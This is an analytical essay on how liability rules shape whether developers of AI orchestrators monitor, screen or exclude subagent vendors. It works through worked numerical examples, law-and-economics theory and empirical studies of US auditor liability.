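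Chu and Qian described another version of the problem in 1995. Under ordinary vicarious liability, an employer often owes nothing unless its employee was negligent, and the employer may hold the best evidence of that negligence, which gives it a strong reason to withhold that evidence. In the leak example, if the orchestrator developer had to pay only when the checker had been careless, it would benefit from having no record of what the checker did. Polinsky and Shavell would make the firm strictly liable, whether or not the employee was careless. According to Kraakman's survey, this reduces the incentive to hide evidence but does not remove it, because monitoring can still help show that the firm was involved at all.

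### Where strict liability still works

The perverse effect applies only to measures that make attribution more likely. Arlen and Kraakman call these policing measures, and include monitoring, investigating and reporting. They distinguish them from preventive measures, such as locking a pharmaceutical warehouse, which make a wrong harder to commit without affecting the chance that anyone traces it. An orchestrator could do something equivalent by giving the checker access only to the few purchase orders it needs from the supplier database.

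Strict liability encourages prevention well because the company can choose whichever measures work best without having to persuade a court that they were the right ones. Suppose that limiting the checker's access costs $100 a job and halves the chance of a leak. With attribution at 30%, the limit saves the developer $150 in expected liability, so the developer adopts it. Under strict liability, orchestrator developers would therefore probably adopt tight permissions and spending caps more readily than detailed logs. Some of these measures would be valuable, but limiting access does not show the developer that a supplier is getting worse.

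Strict liability can also produce monitoring when victims can usually trace the harm anyway. With the other numbers unchanged, the developer will monitor if the chance of attribution without monitoring is above 65%, because it would then expect to pay more than the $650 it expects to pay with monitoring. The chance could easily be that high for the forged invoice, because the furniture maker knows that $40,000 is gone and its payment records show which system approved the transfer. It is probably lower for the leak. The same rule could therefore lead a developer to check approvals carefully but avoid looking for leaks.

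### Negligence, and the harm it leaves out

A negligence rule avoids the perverse effect because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, however much evidence its monitoring produces. If a court would treat monitoring as reasonable care, the orchestrator developer will monitor, because monitoring costs $200 and not monitoring exposes it to $300 in expected damages. It can then use its logs, which counted against it under strict liability, to prove that it took reasonable care.

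Whether negligence produces monitoring still depends on attribution. In this example, the developer would monitor if the suppliers could trace more than 20% of unmonitored leaks. Below that, its expected damages would be under $200 and it would not monitor. Under strict liability, the threshold is 65%.

The court must also know what reasonable monitoring is. Companies will monitor too little if it asks for too little, and waste money if it asks for too much. Uncertainty about the standard can distort behavior even when courts are right on average. Arlen and Kraakman expect courts to judge the use of equipment, such as whether a tape recorder was running, better than human effort, such as how attentively someone listened to the tapes. By that reasoning, courts would judge a software block on outside servers better than a person's review of transcripts. Arlen and Kraakman still think that a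 poorly specified duty will produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none.

Under a negligence rule, liability may not make a company monitor if courts can't distinguish monitoring from cheaper paperwork. If a court would accept a security questionnaire as reasonable care, and filing one costs $5, the orchestrator developer will spend $5 on the questionnaire, rather than more on monitoring, to avoid $300 in expected damages.

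The other weakness of negligence is that it can lead companies to delegate too many jobs. Even with monitoring, each job carries $500 of expected harm, which falls on the suppliers because a careful developer doesn't have to pay for it. Suppose delegating a job to the checker is worth $400 to the furniture maker and the developer together. Monitoring costs $200, so the full cost is $700, and society would be better off if nobody delegated the job. But the companies delegate it anyway, because they pay only for the monitoring.

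Whether that is a defect depends on whether the harm is a cost of the orchestrator developer's business. Sykes argued that a principal may be able to prevent some wrongs that are not properly a cost of its business, and that negligence may then be the better rule. For example, if a criminal would have stolen the same bank details by some other means, charging the orchestrator developer for the whole theft would discourage useful delegation without reducing the suppliers' losses much. But a leak that would never have happened without the delegation is a cost of delegating, and strict liability works better there.

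### Threats to monitor that nobody believes

Some monitoring stops harm directly, as when software blocks a transfer to an unknown server. Other monitoring works because people expect it. For example, an orchestrator developer might announce random audits of its suppliers, hoping that the checker's developer will take more care. Arlen and Kraakman show that strict liability can undermine such announcements.

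Suppose the employees in their example believe the firm's threat to monitor, so only three of them offend. The firm now has no reason to carry out the threat. Monitoring would cost money and raise the chance of a fine for each offense from one in five to one in two, while the number of offenses would stay at three. The employees can work this out, so they don't believe the threat and all five offend. The problem is even worse for investigating and reporting, which happen too late to prevent the offense and can only add to the firm's liability.

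A duty solves this problem if a court can check afterward whether the firm did what it promised. The firm then has its own reason to carry out the audits, and its employees know it. A reputation for carrying out threats can also work, but only if outsiders can see whether the firm follows through.

For AI agents, the people who need convincing are mostly the subagent developers. The checker may behave the same way whether or not its developer expects an audit. The credibility problem is therefore less serious for automatic checks that catch errors as they happen, but it remains serious for audits and for promises to report suppliers that leak data.

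### Dividing damages by the chance of attribution

Arlen and Kraakman's composite rule is meant to combine the strengths of strict liability and negligence. The company is always liable for the harm, but pays much less if it met its duties to monitor, investigate and report. In their formula, each level of damages equals the harm divided by a chance of attribution.

If the orchestrator developer did not meet its duties, it pays $100,000 divided by 30%, or $333,333. If it did, it pays $100,000 divided by 90%, or $111,111. The higher damages for each traced leak make up for the leaks that nobody traces. Without monitoring, there is a 1% chance of a leak and a 30% chance that a leak is traced, so the developer's expected liability is $1,000. With monitoring, the chances are 0.5% and 90%, so its expected liability is $500. Adding the $200 for monitoring gives $700, so the developer monitors.

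The formula divides the harm by the chance of attribution so that this chance cancels out. If *q* is the chance of harm, *p* the chance of attribution and *h* the harm, expected liability is *q* × *p* × (*h* ÷ *p*), which equals *q* × *h*, the expected harm. The company's costs then match society's, so it no longer gains by staying ignorant. It also pays for the $500 of harm that a negligence rule would leave the suppliers to bear, so it would turn down the job worth only $400.

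| Rule | Cost per job without monitoring | Cost per job with monitoring | Does the company monitor? | Expected harm it does not pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $300 | $650 | No | $700 |
| Negligence | $300 | $200 | Yes | $500 |
| Composite liability | $1,000 | $700 | Yes | None |

Dividing the damages would be enough when monitoring stops leaks directly, and a court would not need to decide whether the company had met any duty. Arlen and Kraakman call this simpler version sanction-adjusted strict liability, and knew of no legal system that used it. The duties become necessary when monitoring works through other people's expectations. If the checker's developer already believes that audits will happen, the orchestrator developer expects to pay $500 whether or not it does them, so skipping them saves it $200. Under the composite rule, skipping them would expose it to the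 higher damages.

Arlen and Kraakman recognize that the gap between the two levels of damages must be large enough to make reporting worthwhile as well as monitoring. Suppose the orchestrator developer finds a leak that outsiders would otherwise trace only 30% of the time. Reporting it costs $111,111 for certain. Staying silent costs $333,333 with a probability of 30%, or $100,000 on average, so the developer stays silent. If the lower level of damages stayed at $111,111, the higher level would have to exceed about $370,000 to make reporting worthwhile.

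Another way to deal with the perverse effect is to keep a company's own findings from being used against it. By the end of 1996, at least 18 US states had some form of privilege for environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman find this unsatisfactory because the privilege also prevents the authorities from using the findings against the employees responsible. A narrower rule would protect only the company, but Arlen and Kraakman doubt that any company would trust prosecutors to ignore what it had told them.

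The composite rule's weakness is that courts need to know the chance of attribution, but nobody observes the leaks that were never traced. Suppose a court believes victims trace 60% of unmonitored leaks when the true figure is 30%. The court would set the higher damages at $166,667, and the developer would expect to pay $500 per job without monitoring. Monitoring would still cost it $700 in total, so it would not monitor. Courts would also have to judge whether the company met its duties, which makes the rule as vulnerable to paper compliance as negligence is, although a company that fools the court still pays something for each leak.

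### Damages large enough to ruin the company

Hamdani and Klement (2008) argue in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* that the threat of going out of business can weaken a company's reason to monitor. They were writing about criminal convictions, which can destroy a company through lost licenses and customers even when the fine is modest. Their argument also applies to any other penalty that a company can suffer only once, including damages large enough to bankrupt it.

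In their example, a firm has assets of 100 and two employees, each of whom will certainly commit fraud if nobody monitors them. The authorities detect every fraud, and a single conviction destroys the firm. Moderate monitoring has a 20% chance of preventing each fraud, and extensive monitoring has a 50% chance. The firm's expected loss is 100 with no monitoring, 96 with moderate monitoring and 75 with extensive monitoring. Moderate monitoring prevents a fifth of the fraud on average but reduces the expected loss by only 4, because the firm survives only if it prevents both frauds.

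A fine of 50 for each fraud would work better. The firm would still expect to lose 100 without monitoring, but it would lose 80 with moderate monitoring and 50 with extensive monitoring, because each fraud it prevented would save it money. Fines have the greatest advantage over ruinous penalties when a company cannot eliminate wrongdoing altogether, which Hamdani and Klement think is true of most modern firms.

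An orchestrator developer is an extreme case because it handles so many jobs. If each job has a 1% chance of a leak, at least one leak in 1,000 jobs is almost certain, and monitoring only lowers the probability to 99.3%. If a single leak were enough to shut the company down, it would be spending $200,000 on monitoring to raise its chance of survival by less than one percentage point. It would do better to skip monitoring and take what profit it could before the first leak.

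Reducing the penalty for careful companies does not help if the reduced penalty would still put them out of business. US sentencing guidelines let judges cut a company's fine by up to 95% if it has a good compliance program, but Hamdani and Klement point out that this does not help a company that cannot survive a conviction.

The judgment-proof problem therefore recurs, with the orchestrator's developer in place of the checker's. The composite rule is particularly vulnerable because it relies on damages larger than the harm. In the invoice example, a developer handling a single job would need assets of more than about $233,000 for the rule to make it monitor, even though the harm is only $100,000. A poorer developer cannot pay the higher damages in full, so it gains too little from qualifying for the lower ones. The rule could therefore fail to make many small companies monitor. Arlen and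 Kraakman cite Mark Cohen's finding that 35.7% of organizations convicted of US federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm.

For such companies, Arlen and Kraakman suggest that the government inspect their monitoring before anything goes wrong and fine them if it falls short. A fine for missing audits can be small enough for a start-up to pay, and the start-up can expect it much sooner than a lawsuit over a leak that nobody may ever trace.

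## When would liability lead to exclusion instead of monitoring?

A liable developer can also refuse to send the job. In the invoice example, a batch sent to the outside checker carries $1,000 of expected harm, and $200 of monitoring cuts that to $500. Suppose the batch is worth $1,200 in total to the furniture maker and the two developers, and the orchestrator developer keeps only $240 of that. Society gains $500 if the orchestrator developer monitors the checker and lets it work. But under strict liability, with every leak traced, the orchestrator developer would spend $200 on monitoring and expect to pay $500 in damages. It would refuse the job because it would expect to lose $460.

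Keeping a monitored subagent is good for society when the value of its work exceeds the cost of monitoring plus the remaining harm. The developer weighs the same costs against only its own share of that value. In this example, it would prefer monitoring to refusal only if it kept more than $700 of the $1,200 in value, or about 58%. Refusal also avoids creating logs that could help someone sue.

### Full harm, part of the value

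In *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, Hamdani (2002) built a theory about internet companies around this gap. In April 2000 the band Metallica sued Yale University because students were using its network to reach Napster, a service for swapping music files. Yale promptly blocked Napster. The students lost whatever the service was worth to them, but Yale lost very little because it gave them internet access for free. An auction site, by contrast, loses money on every lawful item it removes, because its fee rises with the sale price.

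An orchestrator developer that takes a percentage of each subagent's earnings would resemble the auction site. One that charges a flat monthly subscription would be closer to Yale, because adding another invoice checker barely changes its revenue.

In principle, the other companies could pay the orchestrator's developer to accept the risk. The furniture maker and the checker's developer together gain $960 from the batch, more than enough to cover the $460 shortfall. Some writers expect competition to produce such deals, but Hamdani thinks that negotiation costs and poor information often prevent them. Both obstacles look serious when software picks subagents during a task. The furniture maker may never learn which checkers the orchestrator turned down, so it wouldn't know to offer more.

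One of Hamdani's remedies is to keep strict liability but scale down the damages. If the orchestrator developer keeps 20% of the value and pays 20% of the harm, its expected damages on an unmonitored batch are $200, less than the $240 it keeps, so it accepts the job. But it also stops monitoring, because monitoring would cost it $200 and save it only $100 in damages. Society gains $200 from the unmonitored job, which is more than if the developer refused it but less than the $500 available with monitoring. The remedy works fully only if the other companies also pay 80% of the monitoring bill. It doesn't work with a flat subscription, because the developer earns nothing extra from the job and so any liability gives it a reason to refuse.

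Negligence does better in this example. A developer that monitors properly spends $200, owes nothing for the remaining harm and keeps $240, so it takes the job and monitors. Exempting the developer from the remaining harm encourages too much delegation when the companies count all the value, but here it offsets the developer's small share. The composite rule lacks this advantage because the developer pays for the remaining harm, so the job again costs it $700. Hamdani also suggests regulating the terms between intermediaries and their users to make private bargains easier.

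### Higher fees can drive out the careful

Instead of refusing risky partners, a developer could charge every subagent vendor for access and use the money to pay damages. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) argues that such a charge may drive out only the law-abiding, not the careless.

In a hypothetical group of 100 vendors, 90 are careful, cause no harm and earn $80 each from access. The other ten are careless and cause $1,000 of expected harm each. None of the vendors can pay damages, and the developer can't tell the two kinds apart. Total expected harm is $10,000, so the developer could cover its liability by charging every vendor $100. But the careful vendors would each lose $20 at that fee, so they would leave. The developer would then have to charge $1,000, because any vendors still paying would be careless.

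The outcome then depends on how much the careless vendors earn. If they earn $300 each, they leave as well and the market closes. If they earn $1,200 each, they pay the $1,000 and stay. The victims receive compensation, but there is as much harm as before and the 90 careful vendors have gone. A careless vendor could plausibly earn that much by cutting corners, or by selling the bank details it collects.

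*An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior* (Huang, 2023) lists the assumptions behind Hamdani's result. The gatekeeper can't reliably distinguish good clients from bad ones, wrongdoers may gain more from its service than honest clients do, and recovering its losses from the wrongdoer afterward is costly. The number of wrongdoers also matters. If seven of the 100 vendors were careless, the fee would be $70 and the careful vendors would stay.

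Testing can keep the market open. Suppose that for $20 per vendor the developer can run forged invoices through each subagent, and that this catches nine of the ten careless vendors without wrongly rejecting anyone. Testing costs $2,000, and the remaining careless vendor causes $1,000 of expected harm. The total is about $33 for each of the 91 vendors admitted, which leaves the careful vendors $47 each. Liability then leads to monitoring, and the developer excludes only careless vendors.

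The table shows results for different levels of test accuracy, assuming that careless vendors earn $300 and that vendors' earnings measure the whole value of their work. Without liability or testing, the market would be worth $200 to society, because careful vendors would add $7,200 and careless ones would cause a net loss of $7,000.

| Careless vendors caught, of 10 | Careful vendors wrongly rejected, of 90 | Fee needed | Do the careful stay? | Net value to society |
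|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | $33 | Yes | $4,500 |
| 5 | 0 | $74 | Yes | $1,700 |
| 4 | 0 | $83 | No, and the market closes | $0 |
| 9 | 45 | $65 | Yes | $900 |
| 9 | 53 | $79 | Yes | $260 |
| 9 | 54 | $81 | No, and the market closes | $0 |

If the test rejects no careful vendors, it has to catch at least half of the careless ones to keep the market open. A test that catches nine careless vendors still closes the market if it costs more than about $62 per vendor. The market stays open even when the test wrongly rejects more than half of the careful vendors, so a working market doesn't prove that the screening is good.

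Automated screening makes two kinds of error, rejecting careful vendors and admitting careless ones, and a developer can choose between them. Suppose two of the models that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested on agent cards performed as well on these vendors as they did in the tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 would admit about 49 careful vendors and no careless ones, while GPT-5.5 would admit about 86 careful vendors and one careless one. GPT-5.5's screening would be worth roughly $2,260 more to society, but it would expose the developer to $1,000 of liability in exchange for 38 more vendors. A developer that keeps less than about $26 per vendor would therefore prefer Haiku's screening. Reading a card costs next to nothing, so the cost of screening would not deter the developer.

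### Clients who choose their own scrutiny

Perhaps vendors could choose how closely the developer examines them, with a higher fee for less scrutiny. Huang shows how that could go wrong with an example of auditors and companies that want to sell shares to the public. Half the companies are honest and gain $500 from going public. The other half are fraudulent, gain $1,000 and cause $800 of harm. Light scrutiny catches half the frauds and heavy scrutiny catches three-quarters, but heavy scrutiny costs more than the extra harm it prevents.

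The auditor charges $400 for no scrutiny, $250 for light and $210 for heavy, because more scrutiny means less liability. Honest companies choose light scrutiny, and fraudulent ones pay $400 for none. With one company of each type, society loses $410, compared with $120 if both received light scrutiny. If damages exceed the harm by 20%, the honest companies switch to heavy scrutiny, but the fraudulent ones still pay for none.

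The example depends on prices that don't adjust to who buys what. If only frauds chose no scrutiny, the auditor would have to charge $800 for it, while light scrutiny for honest companies would cost just $50. The frauds would then do better by posing as honest companies and risking detection. Even so, charging vendors for less scrutiny is a poor way to sort them, because those with the most to hide will pay the most for it.

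Competition between gatekeepers can also lead to excessive screening. In another version of Huang's example, an auditor adopts heavy scrutiny because it repels frauds more than honest companies. With fewer frauds among its clients, the auditor can charge less and attract the honest companies. Its rival is left with the frauds and has to adopt heavy scrutiny too. Both auditors then pay for scrutiny that mainly sends frauds elsewhere, and neither can relax it without attracting frauds. Orchestrator developers could end up in the same position if a careless vendor can apply to all of them.

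### A model in which liability makes platforms screen better

The formal literature on online platforms is more favorable to liability. Hua and Spier (2025), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, model a platform that connects firms with users and charges the firms a price for each interaction. Harmful firms gain more from each interaction than safe firms do, but less than the harm they cause. The platform can raise its price or spend money on audits that detect and block some harmful firms. In the basic version, users are effectively bystanders who can't refuse an interaction, much like the suppliers whose bank details leak.

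If harmful firms can pay for all the harm, they stay away and the platform doesn't need to be liable. If they can pay for only part of it, the outcome depends on whether their liability exceeds their extra profit. In the vendor example, a careless vendor's extra profit is $300 minus $80, or $220. Once a careless vendor expects to pay more than $220 of the $1,000, it values access less than a careful one does, and a high enough price keeps careless vendors out without any audit. Platform liability can then help even if audits are useless, because it makes the platform less willing to cut its price to attract harmful firms.

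Below $220, a higher price drives out careful vendors first, as Hamdani feared, so the platform must audit. With no liability it wouldn't audit, because careless vendors pay the same $80 as everyone else. With full liability it audits too much. It loses $920 on each careless vendor it admits ($1,000 of harm minus the $80 price), but society loses only $700, because the vendor keeps $220 that the platform ignores. Damages of $780 would reduce the platform's loss to $700 and make it audit the right amount. More generally, when safe firms cause no harm and harmful firms can't pay any damages, the best platform liability is the harm minus the harmful firms' extra profit.

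Hua and Spier rule out Hamdani's market collapse by assuming that a safe firm's gain exceeds the average harm per firm, so safe firms could afford to stay even if nobody audited. The vendor example violates this assumption because the average harm is $100 and careful vendors earn $80. With five careless vendors among the 100, the average harm would be $50 and the model would apply. Whether a real market for subagents meets the assumption depends on how common and how dangerous careless vendors are, which nobody has measured.

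The two theories also disagree about wrongful rejections. Hamdani expects a liable intermediary to reject too many honest users. When Hua and Spier add wrongful rejections to their model, the platform audits less, and the best level of liability is the same or higher. The difference comes from how much revenue the intermediary loses by rejecting honest users. Hua and Spier's platform sets its price equal to a safe firm's entire gain, so it loses $80 for each careful vendor it turns away, while Yale lost almost nothing by blocking Napster. How an orchestrator developer charges for subagents could therefore matter as much as the liability rule in determining whether it monitors or excludes them.

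Liability is less useful when customers can protect themselves. In a second version of the model, users are shoppers who can decline to buy and will pay less if they expect harm. If they take account of half the harm, the best level of liability in the vendor example falls from $780 to $560. If they take account of 78% or more, and can see how much the platform audits, the best level is zero, because the platform already audits enough to please them. Some liability remains useful if they can't see the audits. The furniture maker is in that position with forged invoices, since it bears the loss but can't easily see how its orchestrator vets subagents.

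A nonrefundable application fee could improve on all of this. A careless vendor that earns $300 and has a one-in-ten chance of passing the test expects to gain only $30 by applying, so a $40 fee would deter it. Careful vendors always pass, and would pay the $40 to earn $80. The developer would still have to keep testing applicants, because careless vendors would return if it stopped. The fee also fails if careless vendors earn $1,200, because their expected gain is then $120, and careful vendors would not pay a fee high enough to deter them.

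Spier and Van Loo (2025) make a broader case for liability in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, arguing that fear of chilling useful activity doesn't justify broad immunity for platforms. Platforms often profit from bad actors, who pay fees and attract attention, so a platform without liability may exclude too few of them. They find the case for liability strongest when the bad actors can't pay damages and the victims are bystanders. The leak meets both conditions if the checker's developer has few assets.

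### When accurate screening still shrinks the market

Liability can shrink a market even if nobody is wrongly rejected. In *Platform Liability and Innovation*, Jeon, Lefouili and Madio (2026) study a monopoly platform where innovators sell new products and imitators sell cheap copies, some of which infringe the innovators' rights. The platform takes a percentage of each sale. To avoid liability, it must screen for infringing copies at least as thoroughly as the law requires and remove those it finds. By assumption, it never removes a lawful copy.

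Stricter screening removes copies that compete with innovators, which raises innovators' profit per sale. But the copies don't harm buyers and they keep prices down, so some buyers leave the platform when copies are removed. Innovation rises if the extra profit outweighs the loss of customers. Suppose stricter screening raises innovators' profit per sale by 2% and cuts buyers' benefit from each product by 4%. If the platform's commission rate stays the same, innovation rises only if a 1% increase in the value of joining the platform would increase the number of buyers by less than 0.5%.

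Jeon and colleagues find that everyone loses if innovation falls. Innovators earn less, and buyers find fewer products at higher prices. Imitators have less to copy, and the platform pays for screening it didn't want. A small increase in screening raises total welfare if it increases both innovation and the number of buyers, provided the platform doesn't respond by taking a larger percentage.

For orchestrators, this result applies best to subagents that are cheap and useful to the customer but harm a third party, for example by copying a competitor's software. A subagent that approves forged invoices harms the customer, so removing it should attract users. The suppliers' leak falls in between, because the furniture maker may not notice it and could well prefer the cheaper checker.

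In the model, negligence duties are also preferable to strict liability in some markets. Under strict liability, the platform compensates innovators for profits lost to infringing copies, minus its own percentage. It can owe less by taking a larger percentage, which discourages innovators. In the model's simulations, negligence produces more welfare than strict liability when innovators struggle to prove that an infringing copy harmed them, and when buyers gain little from having copies available.

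### Efficient exclusion, and the pull toward in-house subagents

Excluding a subagent is efficient when its work is worth less than the harm it causes and no affordable monitoring would change that. An example is a careless vendor whose work is worth $300 but causes $1,000 of harm that monitoring can't reduce. If $100 of monitoring would reduce the harm to $150, the work would be worth $50 more than it costs, and excluding the vendor would be a mistake. A developer that collects only an $80 fee would still exclude the vendor defensively, because it would have to pay $250 for the monitoring and the remaining harm.

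A developer that refuses outside vendors still has to get the invoices checked, and the obvious substitute is its own subagent. Some of that shift would be good, because a developer that pays for its own software's mistakes but not for an outside vendor's has a reason to outsource risky work. Making it liable for both removes that reason. A developer may also be able to inspect and correct its own subagent more cheaply than a vendor's.

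The shift can go too far, however, because a developer keeps all the profit from its own subagent but only a fee from an outside one. Suppose it collects a $50 fee from each outside vendor, while its own subagent would earn it $30 and cause no harm. Without liability, it prefers the outside vendors. With liability, testing and damages cost it $33 per vendor, leaving $17, so it switches to its own subagent. Society then gets $30 from each in-house replacement instead of the average of about $49 it would have gotten from an outside vendor that passed the test. But $30 is still more than the $2 per vendor society got when nobody tested them, so a liability rule can cause defensive exclusion and still be an improvement.

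In Yusuke Zennyo's model in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third‐Party Goods?*, mandatory platform liability is less likely to help consumers when the platform sells its own goods in competition with its vendors, and more likely to help when the platform faces competition or has weak market power. Zennyo also finds it less likely to help when sellers can't pay damages, whereas Hua and Spier treat that as the main reason to impose it. Zennyo's sellers choose how much to invest in safety, while Hua and Spier's firms are safe or harmful from the start. Zennyo also measures only the effect on consumers.

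Platforms may have commercial reasons to favor their own products even without liability. Hua and Spier cite evidence that some platforms steer users toward their own or high-margin goods. Liability would let an orchestrator developer present the same behavior as caution, and a regulator would struggle to tell whether the motive was caution or self-interest. The regulator could compare refused subagents with accepted ones, but this would help only if the developer had to test its own subagents in the same way.

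Exclusion would probably hurt new vendors most. Suppose that, after testing, a vendor with no track record still has a 5% chance of being careless. Its expected liability is $50, which exceeds the $33 fee, so the developer refuses it even though its work would be worth an average of $41 to society. The developer could admit it for a higher fee, since a careful newcomer earning $80 could pay $50. If the fee is the same for everyone, the newcomer gets no work and can't build the record that would lower its estimated risk. An established vendor could instead promise to cover the developer's losses, but a start-up's promise usually isn't credible without insurance.

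## What did auditors do when their liability changed?

Auditors offer a test of these theories because US legislators and courts have changed how easily people can sue them, and researchers have compared auditors' behavior before and after. A company's managers prepare its accounts. An outside accounting firm, the auditor, then examines them and issues a short, mostly standardized opinion on whether they fairly present the company's finances. If the auditor seriously doubts that the company will last another year, it should add a warning called a going-concern modification.

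An auditor that fears lawsuits can examine the accounts more carefully, which would be effective monitoring. But it can also add warnings mainly to protect itself, or stop working for risky clients.

### Who sues auditors, and who pays them

Shareholders who lose money on false accounts usually sue under federal law. Most rely on Rule 10b-5, which covers fraud, so they have to show that the auditor meant to deceive investors or, in many courts, that it was reckless. That can make ignorance a good defense. *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability* (Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2020) describes a case in which the finance company Doral had overstated its pretax income by about $920 million. A court dismissed the claim against Doral's auditor, PwC, finding it more plausible that Doral had fooled PwC than that PwC had taken part in the fraud. Section 11 of the Securities Act doesn't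 require shareholders to prove the auditor's state of mind, but it covers only false statements in the documents a company files to register securities for sale.

Lenders and other outsiders mostly depend on state negligence law, which the 1931 *Ultramares* decision still strongly influences. The trade magazine CLM counts twelve states that require a near-contractual relationship between the auditor and the outsider, and another 21 that extend the auditor's duty to a limited group it knows will rely on its work. These limits are still changing. On January 16, 2026, a New York court refused to overturn an arbitration panel's finding that the audit firm BDO had negligently approved the fraudulent accounts of several hedge funds. The investors had not hired BDO, but Hedge Fund Law Report's *Court Rules for Investors in Lawsuit Over Negligent Hedge Fund Audits* explains that they succeeded by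 showing a close enough relationship with it. BDO has given notice that it intends to appeal.

Liability matters more for auditors than for many other gatekeepers because the company they examine pays them. An auditor that objects to a client's accounts may lose the client. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) describes how this affects the local offices of large audit firms. An office that earns much of its income from one client has a strong reason to approve that client's accounts, but a failure at a large client would also bring the most expensive lawsuit. Whether the office objects depends partly on whether it worries more about losing the client or being sued.

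Reputation gives auditors a reason to be strict, because investors won't trust an auditor that approves anything. But Eckstein and Shapira argue in *Compliance Gatekeepers* that outside advisers on legal compliance can maintain two reputations, one for strictness among regulators and investors and one for leniency among the managers who hire them. Auditors have less room to do this, because it is easier to find out what went wrong with a company's accounts than with its compliance program.

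The best-known failure is Arthur Andersen, once one of the five largest audit firms. It had approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after years of false reporting. According to Honigsberg and colleagues, the court in the shareholders' lawsuit accepted that Andersen's fees gave it an incentive to ignore warning signs. Andersen's staff had destroyed Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that year. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when little of the firm remained.

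The prospect of damages had not kept Andersen careful. Shareholders had sued it in 1998 over another client, Sunbeam, and it settled for $110 million. A criminal conviction destroyed the firm. Hamdani and Klement think this kind of all-or-nothing penalty can weaken a company's reason to monitor.

### Fewer warnings after 1995

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 greatly reduced auditors' legal risk from shareholders. Before shareholders who allege fraud can demand an auditor's internal documents, they must set out facts that create a "strong inference" that the auditor had the required state of mind. The act also limited joint and several liability, so an auditor that had not knowingly broken the law would usually pay only its own share of the damages.

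*Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2006) examined 694 financially stressed companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 2001. The study checked whether each company's auditor had issued a going-concern warning before the bankruptcy. Auditors were significantly less likely to have done so after the 1995 Reform Act than before it. The drop is more striking because the act also wrote the duty to assess a company's survival into federal law (*The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation*, Journal of Accountancy, 2001), which should have produced more warnings.

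The drop was largest among the six biggest audit firms, which fits the theory that liability most influences those who can pay. By Honigsberg and colleagues' count, the biggest firms made up more than 80% of the auditors that shareholders sued in federal class actions from 1996 to 2004, so they gained most from the new protection.

Comparing the years before and after 1995 can't rule out other explanations, such as the late-1990s boom, which may have made auditors more optimistic about struggling companies. Comparing states is a better test, because auditors in every state experienced the same boom. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) compared financially distressed companies in states with strict and lenient rules on auditors' liability. Auditors were more likely to warn about clients from the strict states.

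Strict states might differ from lenient ones in other ways, so Anantharaman and colleagues also studied two sudden changes in the law. California sharply restricted outsiders' negligence claims against auditors in 1992, and New Jersey did so in 1995. In both states, auditors became significantly less likely to issue warnings than auditors of similar companies elsewhere. This is the strongest evidence that liability itself affected what auditors reported. Gaver, Paterson and Pacini examined 3,107 observations of the money insurers set aside for claims and also found that state liability rules affected auditors' behavior (*The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*).

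### Better auditing, or more caution?

More warnings don't necessarily mean better audits. Suppose 100 of 1,000 distressed companies will go bankrupt, and auditors issue warnings for 40 of those and for 90 of the 900 that will survive. If tougher liability made auditors investigate more thoroughly, they might issue warnings for 60 of the failing companies and still only 90 of the survivors. But if it only made them more nervous, they might issue warnings for 60 failing companies and 180 survivors. In the second case, the auditors know no more than before, and each additional correct warning comes with 4.5 additional false alarms. A false alarm may lead a lender to cut off a healthy company's credit.

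Geiger and colleagues could not have distinguished these cases, because every company in their sample went bankrupt. They would have seen warnings rise from 40% to 60% in both. They showed that auditors missed more failures after 1995, but auditors may also have raised fewer false alarms. The state comparisons include companies that survived, but either cause could still explain a higher rate of warnings.

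Other outcomes offer some evidence that the audits themselves improved. Temple University's *What happens when auditors are sued?* summarizes research by Barbara Su and coauthors, which found that in states where auditors faced more risk of litigation, they produced better audits and their clients found it easier to borrow. Lenders have their own money at stake, so their willingness to lend is more informative than a count of warnings. But it is not conclusive, because a lender that can sue the auditor if a borrower fails has a kind of insurance, and might lend more readily even if the audits were no better.

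Making the client bear more of the risk also seems to help. Between 2000 and 2015, several states rejected a rule that let a negligent auditor blame its client only if the client's carelessness had interfered with the audit. This shifted more of the legal risk to clients. Temple University's *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* summarizes a study by Hyun Jong Park and colleagues, who found that clients then paid higher audit fees and were less likely to have to correct their published accounts. Fewer corrections could mean that nobody found the errors, but the higher fees suggest that auditors were doing more work. This is a reason to keep subagent developers liable when they can pay damages, even if orchestrators are liable too, since the developers may then want someone to check their agents.

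### Two decades of lawsuits

The legal threat to auditors also depends on how often shareholders sue them and win. Honigsberg and colleagues collected 4,682 federal securities class actions filed from January 1996 to June 2016. Of these, 504 named an auditor, and the table shows how the cases against auditors ended. The table's payment figures exclude settlements that did not disclose the auditor's share.

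| Cases filed | Auditors that paid something | Known payments by auditors | Auditors' share of all defendants' payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–98 | 77% | $760 million | 17% |
| 1999–2001 | 70% | $876 million | 7% |
| 2002–04 | 60% | $1,375 million | 6% |
| 2005–07 | 54% | $260 million | 7% |
| 2008–10 | 35% | $275 million | 5% |
| 2011–13 | 38% | $21 million | 5% |

Even the larger sums were small next to the industry's income. From 2002 to 2015, auditors earned about $179 billion in audit fees and paid about $1.9 billion, or roughly 1% of those fees, to settle these cases. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, estimated in 2008 that lawsuits cost audit firms about 15% of their revenue. The two estimates don't directly conflict, because the settlement figure excludes legal fees and many other kinds of lawsuit.

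Honigsberg and colleagues also looked at 793 severe restatements, in which a company cut its previously reported profits by at least 10%. Within a year, shareholders had sued the auditor in about 2% of these cases and the managers in about 10%. Not every restatement means that the auditor was careless, and a suit could be very expensive, as when Ernst & Young paid $335 million over a single client, Cendant. Even so, shareholders would usually not have sued an auditor in federal court for letting a serious error through.

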